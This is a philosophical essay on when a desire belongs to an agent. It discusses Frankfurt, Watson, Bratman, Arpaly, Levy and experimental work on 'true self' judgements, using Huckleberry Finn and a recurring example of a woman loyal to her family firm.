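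Frankfurt anticipated the regress of higher-order desires. He wrote in 1971 that when someone identifies *decisively* with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work can therefore properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want this. Watson thought that this was either an arbitrary refusal to go on or an admission that commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, makes a desire the agent's own. In the second case, orders of desire are irrelevant, because people can commit themselves directly to actions.

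Watson thought that second-order volitions usually come from judgements about what is worth doing. Someone who is deliberating normally asks which course of action is most worth taking, not which desire she wants to be moved by. Suppose a woman concludes that she ought to visit her father in hospital. She will then want to be moved by her desire to visit him rather than by her desire to stay at home. But she has this second-order volition because of her judgement about the visit, so the volition cannot be what gives the judgement its authority.

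### From decision to satisfaction

Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness* conceded that a desire does not gain authority just by being of a higher order. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) reports that Frankfurt also called his earlier remarks about decisive commitment "terribly obscure". In the essay, he compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking it forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once he has no doubts and believes that any accurate check would give the same result. In the same way, a person can decide in favour of a desire without reservation. *Freedom as Satisfaction* (Rostbøll, 2004) explains that, on this account, the decision itself makes the desire fully the person's own.

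The comparison deals with the regress quite well but does less to explain where the authority comes from. A sum has a right answer before anyone adds it up, which is why the man can expect further checks to agree. If a decision *makes* a desire someone's own, there is no earlier answer for later checks to confirm. Perhaps he expects them to confirm that the desire is worth acting on. But then the authority comes from his judgement of the desire's worth, which is close to what Watson had said.

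The philosopher Michael Bratman raised the further difficulty that people can make decisions without knowing it and not identify with them. A man may realise in March that he stopped looking for a flat in January, having evidently decided to go on living with his parents. If the discovery dismays him, he hardly identifies with the decision, although he made it.

An *unreserved* decision seems to require more awareness than this. The man must believe that further inquiry would not change his mind, and he can hardly believe that about a desire he has never considered. He can forget the decision later. Someone who resolved at twenty never to gamble as his father did may still avoid card tables at sixty without remembering why. So a decision can explain how a person owns a desire he no longer thinks about, but not how he owns one he has never noticed.

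Rejecting a desire raises the same issue. David Velleman compared identification to what made Freud's patient the "Rat Man" ill. The patient both loved and hated his father. In Velleman's reading, he fell ill because he acknowledged only the love and tried to dissociate himself from the hatred, which is roughly what Frankfurt prescribes for mixed feelings. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, whereas identification rules out hiding it. Peeters sides with Velleman and still thinks identification is an unhealthy defence. If Frankfurt is right, however, a person cannot have disowned a desire she is unaware of, even if she has not made it her own either.

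Frankfurt later stopped relying on decisions. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he held that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of her whole mind, and consists only in the absence of any tendency to change her condition. She need not think, feel or intend anything in particular. She may even realise that her condition could improve at no cost, and not care. This stops the regress, because the absence of a tendency does not itself need to be endorsed.

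But Velleman and Bratman both noted that someone might accept her desires out of depression or ennui, which are bad reasons for lacking any push to change them. Rostbøll adds that the satisfied person, who need not do anything and may not care about improvement, looks a lot like the wanton. Frankfurt had anticipated this and required this lack of any push to change to be reflective, meaning that it must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of her own condition. But Rostbøll cannot see how she could evaluate her condition without taking a stance on it, which satisfaction was supposed not to involve.

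This may be less of a contradiction than he thinks. A woman can look carefully at every room in her house and find that she has no urge to move anything, without deciding to leave it all as it is. But a depressed woman might look just as carefully and feel no urge either, so the requirement of reflection does not obviously exclude her.

Frankfurt's requirement that a satisfied person understand how things are with her makes a great difference to people who are unaware of what they want. Without it, a woman could easily be satisfied with a higher-order desire she has never noticed, and not notice her satisfaction either. She could also be dissatisfied without noticing. For example, a man who keeps leaving his golf clubs at home "by accident" may be unconsciously resisting his own enthusiasm for golf. Under the requirement, she could still be satisfied without noticing it, but not with a desire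 that was wholly hidden from her. Frankfurt can therefore count such hidden desires as endorsed only by dropping the requirement, which was meant to separate a satisfied person from a wanton.

The fact that a person's desires agree also doesn't show how they came to agree. Rostbøll describes a willing addict who thinks he takes drugs only because he really wants to, but who has adapted his higher-order wish to a craving he could not resist. To exclude this addict, Rostbøll borrows several conditions from the philosopher Richard Double, including self-knowledge and a readiness to criticise one's own desires. These conditions would also exclude many ordinary people, at least for some of their desires.

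According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt revised his view again in reply to Watson. He described identification as *acceptance*, which involves neither approving of a desire nor thinking it important. A vain man who has stopped fighting his vanity may accept it in this sense and still think it a fault. This revision makes it easier for a desire to count as a person's own, but she normally has to know about a desire before she can accept it.

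### Watson's values

Watson thought that a desire is an agent's own when it comes from what she *values*. Valuing something involves wanting it, but people also want things that they do not value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value in doing this, not even a little that is outweighed by the reasons against it.

The same can be true of a lasting desire. Watson contrasted a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him with one who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The first man thinks he is giving up something of value, but the second does not, because he does not count his inclinations as even a slight reason for acting on them.

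On this account, an agent is free to the extent that her values determine what she does. The account also offers an explanation of why her values have authority. She can step back from any particular desire, but she can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything.

But people do not always feel estranged from themselves when they act against their values. Someone who stays up until three to finish a thriller may think sleep would be better and still enjoy herself wholeheartedly. Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that a person may freely act on a desire she does not value as best.

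Whether a person can have values without knowing it depends on how one reads Watson's definition. Watson suggested that an agent's values are the principles and ends the agent articulates, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admitted that it is something of a fiction to say most people have such articulate systems. If an agent's values are what she *would* articulate in such a moment, she can have values she has never stated. She can also have values she now denies, if only self-deception stops her from seeing them. But on this reading she cannot have a value she could never put into words. The philosopher Charles Taylor tied evaluation to language even more closely.

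The phrase "would say" also needs limits. If a woman says that solitude matters to her only after ten years of reading, travelling and arguing, she may have acquired the value during those years. Watson's cool moment is supposed to remove distortions such as anger or drink. What she says in that moment is better evidence of what she already values if she did not need many new experiences or arguments to reach it.

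### Bratman's policies

Bratman located the agent's standpoint in *self-governing policies*, which are general intentions about what to count as a reason. Killmister's *The Woody Allen Puzzle* quotes his description of such a policy as one of treating a desire, or what it is for, "as a justifying consideration" in practical reasoning. For example, a woman may regularly feel envy but have a policy of giving it no weight when she decides how to vote on a colleague's promotion.

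Policies get their authority from their role over time. Like plans, and unlike passing cravings, they connect what a person does this year with what she did last year and expects to do next year. In Bratman's view, this kind of continuity is part of what makes her one agent over time. Bratman also borrowed the idea of satisfaction but used it more narrowly, to require that a policy not conflict with the agent's other policies of this kind. The regress does not start again, because the policy's authority comes from its role and not from a further policy that endorses it.

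The account also distinguishes giving in to a desire because its object seems worth having from giving in only to make the desire stop. An addict who takes a drug only to end his craving treats the craving as a nuisance, like an itch. According to Bratman, he has not endorsed his desire in the sense that would make it his own, even if he wants it to move him.

A person can probably have a policy without ever formulating it. A doctor may never let her dislike of a patient affect how long she spends with him, although she has never resolved not to. This is a policy and not just a habit because she would regard an exception as a lapse and correct for it next time. It is tacit because she would probably recognise it at once if someone asked her about it. It is harder to make sense of a policy that the agent would sincerely deny. If she neither recognises a rule nor treats departures from it as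 lapses, the pattern in her conduct looks like a disposition rather than a policy. Perhaps she could treat them as lapses without admitting it, by feeling guilty and inventing another explanation for the guilt, but an observer would need a good deal of evidence to prefer that description.

### Desires that people act on and think unreasonable

Killmister describes people who pose a problem for all these accounts. One knows that Twinkies are disgusting but wants one anyway, and another has a phobia of karaoke that she considers absurd. Such people sometimes make the unreasonable attitude part of who they are, and then treat it as a reason. Killmister names the puzzle after the characters Woody Allen plays, who know that their anxieties are unjustified but still live by them.

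Her most useful example is Sally, who is afraid of flying. Sally knows that flying is much safer than driving, but she acts on her fear and drives to her holiday. She wants the fear to move her, so on Frankfurt's original theory she acts freely. For Bratman, it also matters why she gives in to the fear. If she only wants to avoid a miserable flight, she is like the addict who wants relief. But she may instead see strong emotions as a compass and feel that ignoring this one would be untrue to herself. She then treats the fear as a justifying consideration, and her choice fully meets Bratman's condition, although she still thinks the fear is irrational.

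A theory based on alienation has the opposite problem. The philosopher John Christman held that a person is autonomous if she would not feel alienated from her desire on learning where it came from. If Sally feels alienated from her fear, she is not autonomous on this view, even though she acts on what she takes to be a good reason.

Killmister's solution is to distinguish two kinds of endorsement. A person may endorse an attitude as *reasonable*, by whatever standard she thinks appropriate, or she may endorse it as a *reason for action*. Sally endorses hers only as a reason for action. Killmister treats autonomy as having several dimensions, so Sally can do well on one and badly on another.

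Someone might object that Sally is not really divided, because her opinion that the fear is irrational is about aeroplanes, while her view that she should act on it is about how to live. It isn't obvious that she governs herself any less than a man who finds his sense of humour childish but keeps telling jokes. But this objection doesn't undermine Killmister's distinction, since it relies on the two endorsements being about different things.

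Killmister counts an agent as finding an attitude reasonable as long as she does not judge it irrational, unfitting, immoral or the like. Oddly, a desire she has never noticed meets this standard automatically, because she has made no judgement about it. But she cannot endorse the desire as a reason if she does not know she has it. She may still count its object as a reason. A man who is unaware that he longs for his father's approval may think that his father's opinion is a good reason to repaint the fence.

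### Whether Ines's loyalty is her own

Ines says that she wants to leave the family firm and has no wish to feel otherwise, but she keeps renewing her contract. Suppose she is loyal to the firm without recognising it. On Frankfurt's 1971 theory, the loyalty could already be her own, because she might have an unconscious second-order volition that it should win. Her remark suggests the opposite volition, although having no wish to feel otherwise is weaker than wanting the desire to leave to win. If she has second-order desires on both sides and cannot choose between them, she may have no second-order volition at all. Frankfurt thought that such a conflict, if severe, could leave someone a bystander to her own actions, and Ines seems a little like such a bystander when she signs a contract every year while talking about leaving.

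If identification takes an unreserved decision, the loyalty is not hers, because she has decided to sign but not to be moved by loyalty. Her desire to leave may not be hers either, since each signature suggests that she has reservations about leaving. If identification takes satisfaction, the answer is less clear. She is ashamed of how the firm treats its customers, not of caring about them, so nothing so far suggests that she is trying to get rid of her loyalty. But on Frankfurt's account she would also need a higher-order desire in favour of the loyalty, and if the satisfaction has to be reflective, she would have to understand what she felt.

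Applying Bratman's account means looking at how she reasons each spring when the contract arrives. If she thinks mainly about the quarrel she would face at home, she signs to avoid it. But suppose she thinks about the customers who would be left to a careless successor, treats that as settling the question, and would feel she had let herself down if she ignored it. Then she may have a tacit policy of counting their interests, and that policy would be hers even if she had never called it loyalty. It might not be a policy of staying, though, because she could look after the customers by finding a good successor.

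Watson discussed a case rather like Ines's. A person may be reluctant to move away from her family only because of how she grew up. If she does not judge that she ought to stay, her reluctance does not express her values, however guilty she feels at the thought of leaving. So Ines's shame cannot by itself show that she values the firm. It would help to know what she would say, when calm, if someone asked her what the firm owes to customers of thirty years. If she answered at once and with conviction, she would probably be stating a value she already had, but if she needed months of thought, she might be forming a new one.

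She might also discover her loyalty, think it ridiculous because the firm has never treated her especially well, and then sign again because she is the sort of person who stays. In Killmister's terms, she would endorse her loyalty as a reason without finding it reasonable. Before the discovery she had, if anything, done the reverse. The loyalty may have shaped her working life just as much before the discovery as after it. That could be what matters on a view Scanlon describes, where a desire may be truly part of someone because of its role in her life and not because she freely adopted it.

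## Whether a desire can be the agent's own without endorsement

In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) based a theory of praise and blame on the idea that a desire's role in someone's life can make it her own. They objected to theories like Frankfurt's and Watson's, which identify the agent's "real self" with one privileged part of her mind, such as her higher-order volitions or considered values. On their whole-self view, an action expresses the agent to the degree that the beliefs and desires behind it fit into her personality as a whole.

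### Depth and conflict

Arpaly and Schroeder call this fit *integration*. A belief or desire is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with the person's other deep mental states. Roughly, a desire is deep if much of what she does and feels depends on it and she could not easily lose it.

A desire can be strong without being deep. Imagine two shoplifters. One is a kleptomaniac who feels a sudden, powerful urge at cosmetics counters, steals lipsticks she never uses and is miserable afterwards. Her urge has almost no connection with anything else she wants. The other steals because he thinks rules don't apply to him, and he shows the same attitude when he parks, pays his taxes and borrows money. On the whole-self view, his theft is much more fully his own than hers is, even if he has never noticed this attitude in himself.

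Endorsement still matters on this view. A smoker who has hated his craving for twenty years has a deep attitude that conflicts with it, which makes the craving less his own. But his hatred counts because it is deep, not because it is about another desire, so a faint wish to be an opera lover would count for very little. The view also avoids the regress that troubled Frankfurt, since a desire can be deep without anyone approving of its depth.

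People sometimes feel that their urges are alien to them. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* quotes the writer Josh Hanagarne, who thought of his Tourette's syndrome as a parasite and named it Misty. A blogger with misophonia, which makes harmless repetitive sounds unbearable, described her rage at them as a demon. Such feelings are often accurate, and the whole-self view can explain why. These urges have few ties to the rest of the person's mind.

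But people can also feel alienated from desires that have many such ties. Arpaly imagined Lynn, who discovers that she is a lesbian and would much rather not have such desires. A favourite professor would probably tell Lynn to accept who she is, but the philosophical literature on endorsement seems to imply that the desires are not truly hers. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* replies that "deep self" has two meanings. Lynn's desires may be authentic, meaning that they are genuinely part of who she is, and still lack the authority to speak for her when she acts. If she acted on them without in some sense valuing, endorsing, planning or caring about what she did, her action would be compulsive or lack her authorisation.

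The distinction is useful, but much depends on what "caring" means. Suppose Lynn meets a woman she likes, carefully chooses a restaurant and enjoys the evening, while still wishing that she herself were different. It would be odd to call her compelled. If this is because she cares about the woman despite disapproving of her own desire, then a desire can have authority without endorsement, and the two positions are quite close.

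The whole-self view doesn't fully support the professor either. If Lynn grew up devout, her desires may be less integrated because they conflict with many of her deep beliefs. But those beliefs conflict with her desires just as much, so they are in no better position. On this view Lynn is divided, at least for now.

Another worry is that integration may have a bad history, since a strict enough upbringing might leave someone with no conflicting desires. Metapsychology's *Unprincipled Virtue*, a review of a later book by Arpaly, reports her answer that people are responsible for many attitudes they never controlled, including beliefs they learned as children. She suspects that her critics want to minimise the role of luck in making people who they are. Her reply is fair for ordinary childhoods, which nobody chooses, but less convincing for a cult that sets out to remove every desire that might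 resist it, because other people have then partly created the members' harmony.

### Huckleberry Finn on the river

The best-known example of an unendorsed but admirable desire comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape slavery on a raft down the Mississippi. As they get close to where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He decides to go ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

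As Huck paddles away, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Then two men looking for runaway slaves ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He believes he has been weak and wicked. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment *akrasia*, and Arpaly and Schroeder call Huck's case *inverse akrasia* because what he does is right.

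In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) treats this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, which can move someone to act but is not a judgement about what he ought to do. Bennett notes that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of conscience, which supplies principles and arguments. Jim's words only weaken Huck's resolve and make him feel sick, without making him think about the claims of friendship. Afterwards Huck gives up his morality rather than revising it, and resolves to do whatever comes handiest.

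Bennett concludes that people should test their principles against their sympathies without giving the sympathies a "blank cheque", and his other examples show why. Heinrich Himmler felt some sympathy and overrode it for the sake of a vile morality. The theologian Jonathan Edwards, who approved of eternal torment, seems to have had little sympathy to override. But a mother who keeps her frightened, sick child away from the doctor acts on sympathy when she shouldn't.

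In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly thinks that Huck may have acted for a good reason without knowing it. She starts from Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices only because honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but deserves no moral credit, because what makes fair prices right has nothing to do with why he charges them. Wanting to do right is not enough for credit either. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks it is wrong to kill Jews but not people in general, and who refrains from killing Tamara only because she is Jewish. Ron is trying to be moral, but he acts on a morally irrelevant fact, that Tamara is Jewish.

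In Arpaly's reading, Huck is the reverse of Ron. During their journey he constantly notices that Jim shares his language, knowledge, ignorance and superstitions. He begins to treat Jim as a friend and, to his own surprise, apologises to him. He never concludes that Jim is his equal, but he has come to see him as a person, which is largely why he is so reluctant to betray him. Arpaly compares Huck to people with liberal opinions who cross the road when someone of another race approaches, except that Huck's reactions are more egalitarian than his racist opinions.

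Her argument has three premises:

1. Someone deserves praise for a right action if he did it for the reasons that make it right.
2. A person can act for such reasons without believing that they make the action right.
3. Huck protected Jim, at least in large part, because Jim is a person.

It follows that Huck deserves praise for an action he believed was wrong. Bennett's reading conflicts with the third premise, since he thinks Huck acts from a feeling, while Arpaly thinks he acts for a reason. Arpaly accepts that whether Huck deserves praise depends on his motives, and that he would deserve none if he were moved by some instinct, like the fondness people have for animals with big eyes. She is a little unfair to Bennett, though, when she says his Huck is merely squeamish. Bennett describes Huck's sympathies as "wide and deep", and approvingly quotes a critic who speaks of Huck's love for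 Jim.

The novel gives Arpaly some support. Jim's gratitude and trust, rather than the sight of chains or tears, weaken Huck's resolve. Bennett observes that promises to slaves probably don't count in Huck's morality, and infers that Jim's remark about a promise gave Huck no reason to change his plan. But the remark makes Huck feel sick, which is easier to understand if he already sees Jim as someone he can owe something to. This isn't conclusive, because Huck feels guilty very easily, and later in the novel he feels to blame for something he knows he had nothing to do with.

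Even if Huck deserves praise, it doesn't follow that his sympathy is his own unless people are responsible only for actions that express who they really are. Rudy-Hiller rejects that premise in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*. He imagines a Huck who has the same deep feelings but masters them and hands Jim over. This Huck seems blameworthy, although his action goes against what he cares about most.

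Rudy-Hiller's main target is the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who thinks that a person's self consists of what she cares about. In Sripada's account, someone who cares about a thing has desires about it for its own sake, is committed to keeping those desires, tends to judge it favourably, and has emotions that depend on how it fares. She need not endorse caring about it or know that she does. She can also be wrong about what she cares about, like a man from a puritanical family who thinks he cares about sexual propriety but has none of these dispositions.

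A defender of Sripada might say that if Huck handed Jim over, that would show he cared at least a little about property. Rudy-Hiller answers that people can feel bound by a rule they don't care about. A man who has kept a kosher diet since childhood may suddenly realise that he doesn't care about its rules at all.

The whole-self view can handle these cases better because it allows for degrees. A Huck who betrays Jim against his deepest feelings would be less to blame than an eager slave-catcher, but could still be to blame. However, if people can be responsible for actions that barely express them, then the praise Huck deserves doesn't prove that his sympathy is his own. Better evidence is that his sympathy grows as he gets to know Jim and outweighs beliefs he has held all his life.

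### Responsibility for what one is not aware of

Huck knows that he can't bring himself to betray Jim, though he misunderstands why. In other cases, people don't know they have the attitude at all. In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), the philosopher Angela Smith describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. When she realised it some days later, she was mortified and rang to apologise. She hadn't chosen to forget, but the apology seemed appropriate.

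The first premise of Smith's explanation is that people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgements about what matters. By "judgements" she means tendencies to treat things as important, which a person may never have put into words and may discover only from her own reactions. The second premise is that these tendencies normally affect what people notice, remember and feel. It follows that a person can be answerable for an attitude she neither chose nor knew about, because it makes sense to ask her to justify it, as it would not with a headache. If someone forgets a friend's birthday because she is exhausted, and not because the friend matters little to her, Smith's view gives less reason to criticise her.

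George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) goes further with the case of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. This normally takes only a few minutes, but this time she gets drawn into a long dispute about a punishment, forgets the dog and returns hours later to find it unconscious. Alessandra has no hidden wish to harm the dog, and she may love it dearly.

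Sher thinks Alessandra is to blame even though she forgot the dog. He denies that people are responsible only for what they are aware of. A person, he argues, includes the attitudes and traits that give rise to her conscious thoughts. If she fails to recognise that she is doing wrong, she is responsible when that failure falls below a reasonable standard and results from those attitudes and traits. But the second condition is easy to meet, since most lapses have something to do with a person's character. Alessandra may have forgotten the dog because she is so devoted to her children. If Sher's argument works, it makes people responsible for much more than what they want, so it can't show that an unnoticed desire is the agent's own.

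Neil Levy took the opposite side in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He argued that an agent is responsible for an action only if she is aware of the facts that give it its moral significance. She needn't be thinking about them, as long as the information is readily available to her and guides what she does. A tacit preference could meet this standard, but a preference she would sincerely deny normally could not.

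One of Levy's premises is close to the whole-self view. He thinks that for an action to express a person's moral outlook, it must be open to influence from her attitudes in general. His other premise comes from a theory of the mind on which consciousness makes information available to many mental processes at once. Levy argues that the rest of a person's attitudes can constrain what she is about to do only when the relevant information is available in this way. An employer may reject a woman because of a bias he doesn't know he has, without his sincere belief in equality having any opportunity to counteract it. For Levy, this decision doesn't express the employer as a whole. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* mentions a related challenge from Levy, that an attitude can cause an action without the action expressing it. Sripada and the philosopher David Shoemaker responded by requiring that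 the content of the motive also fit the content of the deeper attitude.

Smith and Levy agree that responsibility depends on a person's evaluative outlook, whereas Sher thinks a person can be responsible for a lapse that reflects no evaluation. Smith and Levy disagree about whether an unconscious attitude can belong to a person's outlook, and their dispute is partly empirical. If unconscious attitudes respond only to crude associations, Levy is right that they are poorly connected with the rest of the mind. If they also change with new evidence, as Arpaly thinks Huck's attitude to Jim does, a person can integrate a good deal into the rest of the mind without being aware of it.

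Levy's requirement doesn't obviously exclude Huck. Huck knows that Jim trusts him and wants to be free, and that the men with guns would take Jim back. He doesn't know that these facts make it right to protect Jim, but Levy requires him to be aware only of the facts, not of their moral importance.

The same distinction helps with Ines, who keeps signing her contract while saying that she wants to leave. If she knows that her family puts off finding a successor whenever she signs, even Levy could hold her responsible for the delay, whether or not she also knows that she signs out of loyalty. It is harder to say whether she deserves credit for the loyalty. Smith could give her credit if her shame over neglected customers reflects a judgement that they matter. Levy would find that harder if Ines sincerely denied caring about them, unless she was aware of enough of the other facts that made signing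 an act of loyalty.

### How people attribute a true self

In three studies, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to regard the parts of someone's mind that they consider morally good as belonging to her "true self", the person she is deep down. In the first study, 130 participants read about people whose behaviour had changed for better or worse. In one example, a man used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. Participants thought that changes for the better reflected the person's true self more often than changes for the worse did. The second study repeated this result and found that the participants' own moral values influenced their answers.

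The third study set a man's considered beliefs against his feelings. Each participant read one of two versions and said whether the man's *belief* was part of his true self. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, describe the design and the results:

| What the man believes on reflection | What he feels | Liberals tended to place the belief | Conservatives tended to place the belief |
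|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is acceptable | Strong distaste for people who engage in it | Inside his true self | Outside it |
| Homosexuality is wrong | A strong desire to sleep with other men | Outside his true self | Inside it |

Everyone would have placed the belief inside the true self in both versions if people always identified that self with reflection, and outside it if they always identified it with feeling. Instead, liberals and conservatives read the same facts about the man's mind and disagreed about which part of it was his true self.

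In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman replicated the first two studies with about 800 people online. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before Lee and Feldman collected any data. Chambers (2025) reports in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* that both original findings held up. Participants saw more of the true self in morally good changes than in bad or neutral ones, and more in changes that agreed with their own moral and political views, whether they were liberal or conservative. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the study of the man's conflicting belief and feelings.

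The effect was smaller in the replication. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, compares answers to the first study's forced-choice question using partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in answers is associated with the moral direction of the change, after setting aside other measured factors. It was 0.39 in the original study (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51) and 0.20 in the replication (0.16 to 0.23). The effect is still substantial, but the original study probably overestimated it.

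Factors other than goodness also influenced true-self judgements. In their *Reply to decision letter #372*, Lee and Feldman report that neutral changes scored lower on the true-self measure than both good and bad ones. A man who becomes cruel therefore seems to reveal more of himself than one who changes in a morally neutral way. Their exploratory analyses also linked true-self judgements to social norms, so participants may partly have been responding to what is normal or expected. One reviewer noted that participants gave their political views before the main task, which might have encouraged answers consistent with those views, though he doubted that this could explain such solid effects.

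The tendency doesn't depend on having a high opinion of people. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, found it even among Americans who scored high on a measure of misanthropy. They also found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

This research bears directly on Huck. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe describe an earlier experiment in which some participants read about a man who shares the racist views of his society but feels a pull towards racial equality, and sometimes acts on it. He wishes he could stop feeling it. Others read about a man who believes in equality but feels a pull towards discrimination and wishes he didn't. Participants tended to say that the first man valued equality but that the second did not value discrimination, although each man rejected the pull he felt.

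Newman, De Freitas and Knobe propose that people's belief that the true self is good explains this difference, and similar ones in judgements of happiness, weakness of will, praise and blame. They reused materials from the earlier studies and added questions about the true self. The answers statistically accounted for much of the pattern. When they directly changed participants' beliefs about the true self, other judgements changed too.

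So readers may be confident that Huck's sympathy is the real Huck partly because they approve of it. If so, their confidence is weaker evidence for the whole-self view. On that view, if the two men's pulls are equally deep and meet equal resistance, each belongs to its owner equally, but participants did not treat them equally. Arpaly is more even-handed than the participants, since she also condemns the liberal whose gut reactions are racist.

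### When the desire is morally neutral

Knobe (2024) argues in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* that the same tendency has misled philosophers about endorsement. His example is Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by saying that she rejects it. In a reversed version of the case, Sandra is averse to heroin and wishes she weren't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. Knobe says that people still tend to side with the desire to avoid heroin, although she now rejects it.

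The reversed case is not quite a fair test. Sandra wants to lose her aversion only so that she can fit in, and she would probably stop wanting this if she found other friends. Someone who thinks endorsement matters could reasonably say this wish is too shallow to represent her.

Knobe then removes the moral difference. Sandra is now a student who strongly wants to study subject A but always concludes on reflection that she should concentrate on subject B. She stays up at night reading about A and writes about it in her journal, and she wishes she could stop wanting to study it. According to Knobe, most people think her desire for A comes from her true self, so in this case reflective endorsement makes a desire seem less truly hers. He suggests that philosophers came to associate the true self with reflection because the urges people reject in real life are so often bad.

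Knobe's post cites no study for this claim about neutral desires. The research on good and bad changes shows only that moral values affect people's answers, not what people think when those values are absent. His example also gives the desire for A several signs of depth. Sandra loses sleep over A and keeps returning to it for its own sake, whereas her only reason for choosing B is her opinion that she ought to study it. People who side with A may therefore be responding to the desire's depth, as Arpaly and Schroeder would recommend, rather than to a lack of reflection. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give Sandra an equally persistent interest in B or make her desire for A a recent whim.

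### From attribution to ownership

Experiments of this kind show how people decide what belongs to a true self, but not whether anyone has one. *The Psychologist* reports that Nina Strohminger and her colleagues doubt that true selves exist, because people's views about the true self vary so much with their own ideas of what is good. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* replies that the term may still refer to something real. The mind might consist of several parts with competing desires, some perhaps unconscious, and people might be picking out a particular group of them.

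The disagreement between liberals and conservatives doesn't show which of these positions is right. Two doctors may disagree about a patient because of their prejudices even though the patient has a particular disease. But if there is a fact about which attitudes belong to the man in the third study, at least one group was wrong about him, and neither had noticed anything about his mind that the other had missed. Unless an attitude's moral quality helps determine whose it is, both groups should trust their impressions less.

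The findings also don't affect most of the philosophical arguments. They can't refute Watson's claim that an agent judges her desires from the standpoint of her values, or Levy's claim that unconscious attitudes escape the scrutiny of the rest of the mind, because neither claim is about what most people would say. The findings matter most where a theory relies on a strong impression of one admirable or shameful case. Relatives of Ines who prize loyalty will probably find it obvious that the real Ines wants to stay, while friends who prize independence will find it equally obvious that she wants to go. Both would do better to ask how long she has had each desire, what else in her life depends on it, and whether it persists when she has nothing to gain by it.

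## What shows that an agent has a preference it does not avow

The depth of Ines's loyalty matters only if she is loyal at all. She says she wants to leave, but her relatives think her conduct shows otherwise. Whether her conduct can count for more than what she says depends partly on what a desire is.

### Desires as patterns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, enjoy the thought of it, find her mind returning to it and think that tea is a good idea. On the *dispositional* view, wanting tea consists in being disposed to do such things when the occasion arises. Some philosophers count only the disposition to act, while others count the disposition to feel pleasure or to notice reasons in favour of what one wants. *Holistic* theories require enough of these signs, but no particular one.

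A person can have a disposition without knowing it. A man might turn down every job that would take him far from his former wife and give a different reason each time. If his refusals fit the right kind of pattern, he wants to stay near her, whatever he believes about himself. The dispositional view therefore has no special difficulty with unconscious desires.

Views that identify desires with felt experiences, such as pleasure, imply that someone who feels nothing has no desire. Their defenders can say that such a person has only a disposition to form one, but then they have trouble explaining why Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen before she has thought about tea. The natural explanation is that she already wanted to know what tea was available. A theory that identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure avoids this problem. Ines could be disposed to feel pleased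 whenever an old customer is well treated without ever connecting the pleasure with the firm.

### How anyone knows what she wants

If desires are dispositions, it is odd that people often know what they want without checking how they behave. Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, presents this as three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

1. All desires are dispositional states.
2. People have privileged access to some of their desires.
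3. Nobody has privileged access to a dispositional state.

Peterson uses "privileged access" to mean very secure knowledge that a person gets by a method nobody else could use. His example is Carson, whose car breaks down in the Nevada desert. Carson walks until his water runs out, and judges that he wants water without having to observe his own behaviour. The third claim comes from the philosopher Brie Gertler. To know that one has a disposition is to know what one would do in certain conditions, and the evidence for that may be one's past behaviour, which other people can observe too.

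Peterson rejects the first claim. He thinks some desires have a felt quality, which he calls attraction, and that Carson knows his desire by feeling it. Someone might defend the first claim by saying that Carson infers a disposition from inner promptings that only he can feel. In *A puzzle about desire*, Peterson replies that promptings reliable enough to support this inference would themselves be desires that are not dispositions. The philosopher Michael Smith told Peterson that he himself would reject the third claim instead.

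Peterson denies only that *all* desires are dispositions, so a person may still have dispositional desires that she does not feel. Peterson might learn that he wants someone's affection by noticing that he stutters around her, or from a psychologist, but anyone else could learn it in the same ways. Ines's word is therefore good evidence that she feels drawn to leaving. It is much weaker evidence that she has no disposition to stay, and the mistakes people make in explaining their own behaviour weaken it further.

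### Changing the means and meeting the goal

People can be disposed to do things they don't want to do, as a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter. This is why the most widely held theory of desire refers to doing whatever one *believes* will bring about what one wants. The theory suggests a test, which is to change which action would achieve the supposed goal and see whether the behaviour changes too. A man who drives to his old office a week after the firm has moved is following a habit. Someone who blinks when a ball flies at the window in front of her, even though she knows the glass will stop it, is showing a reflex.

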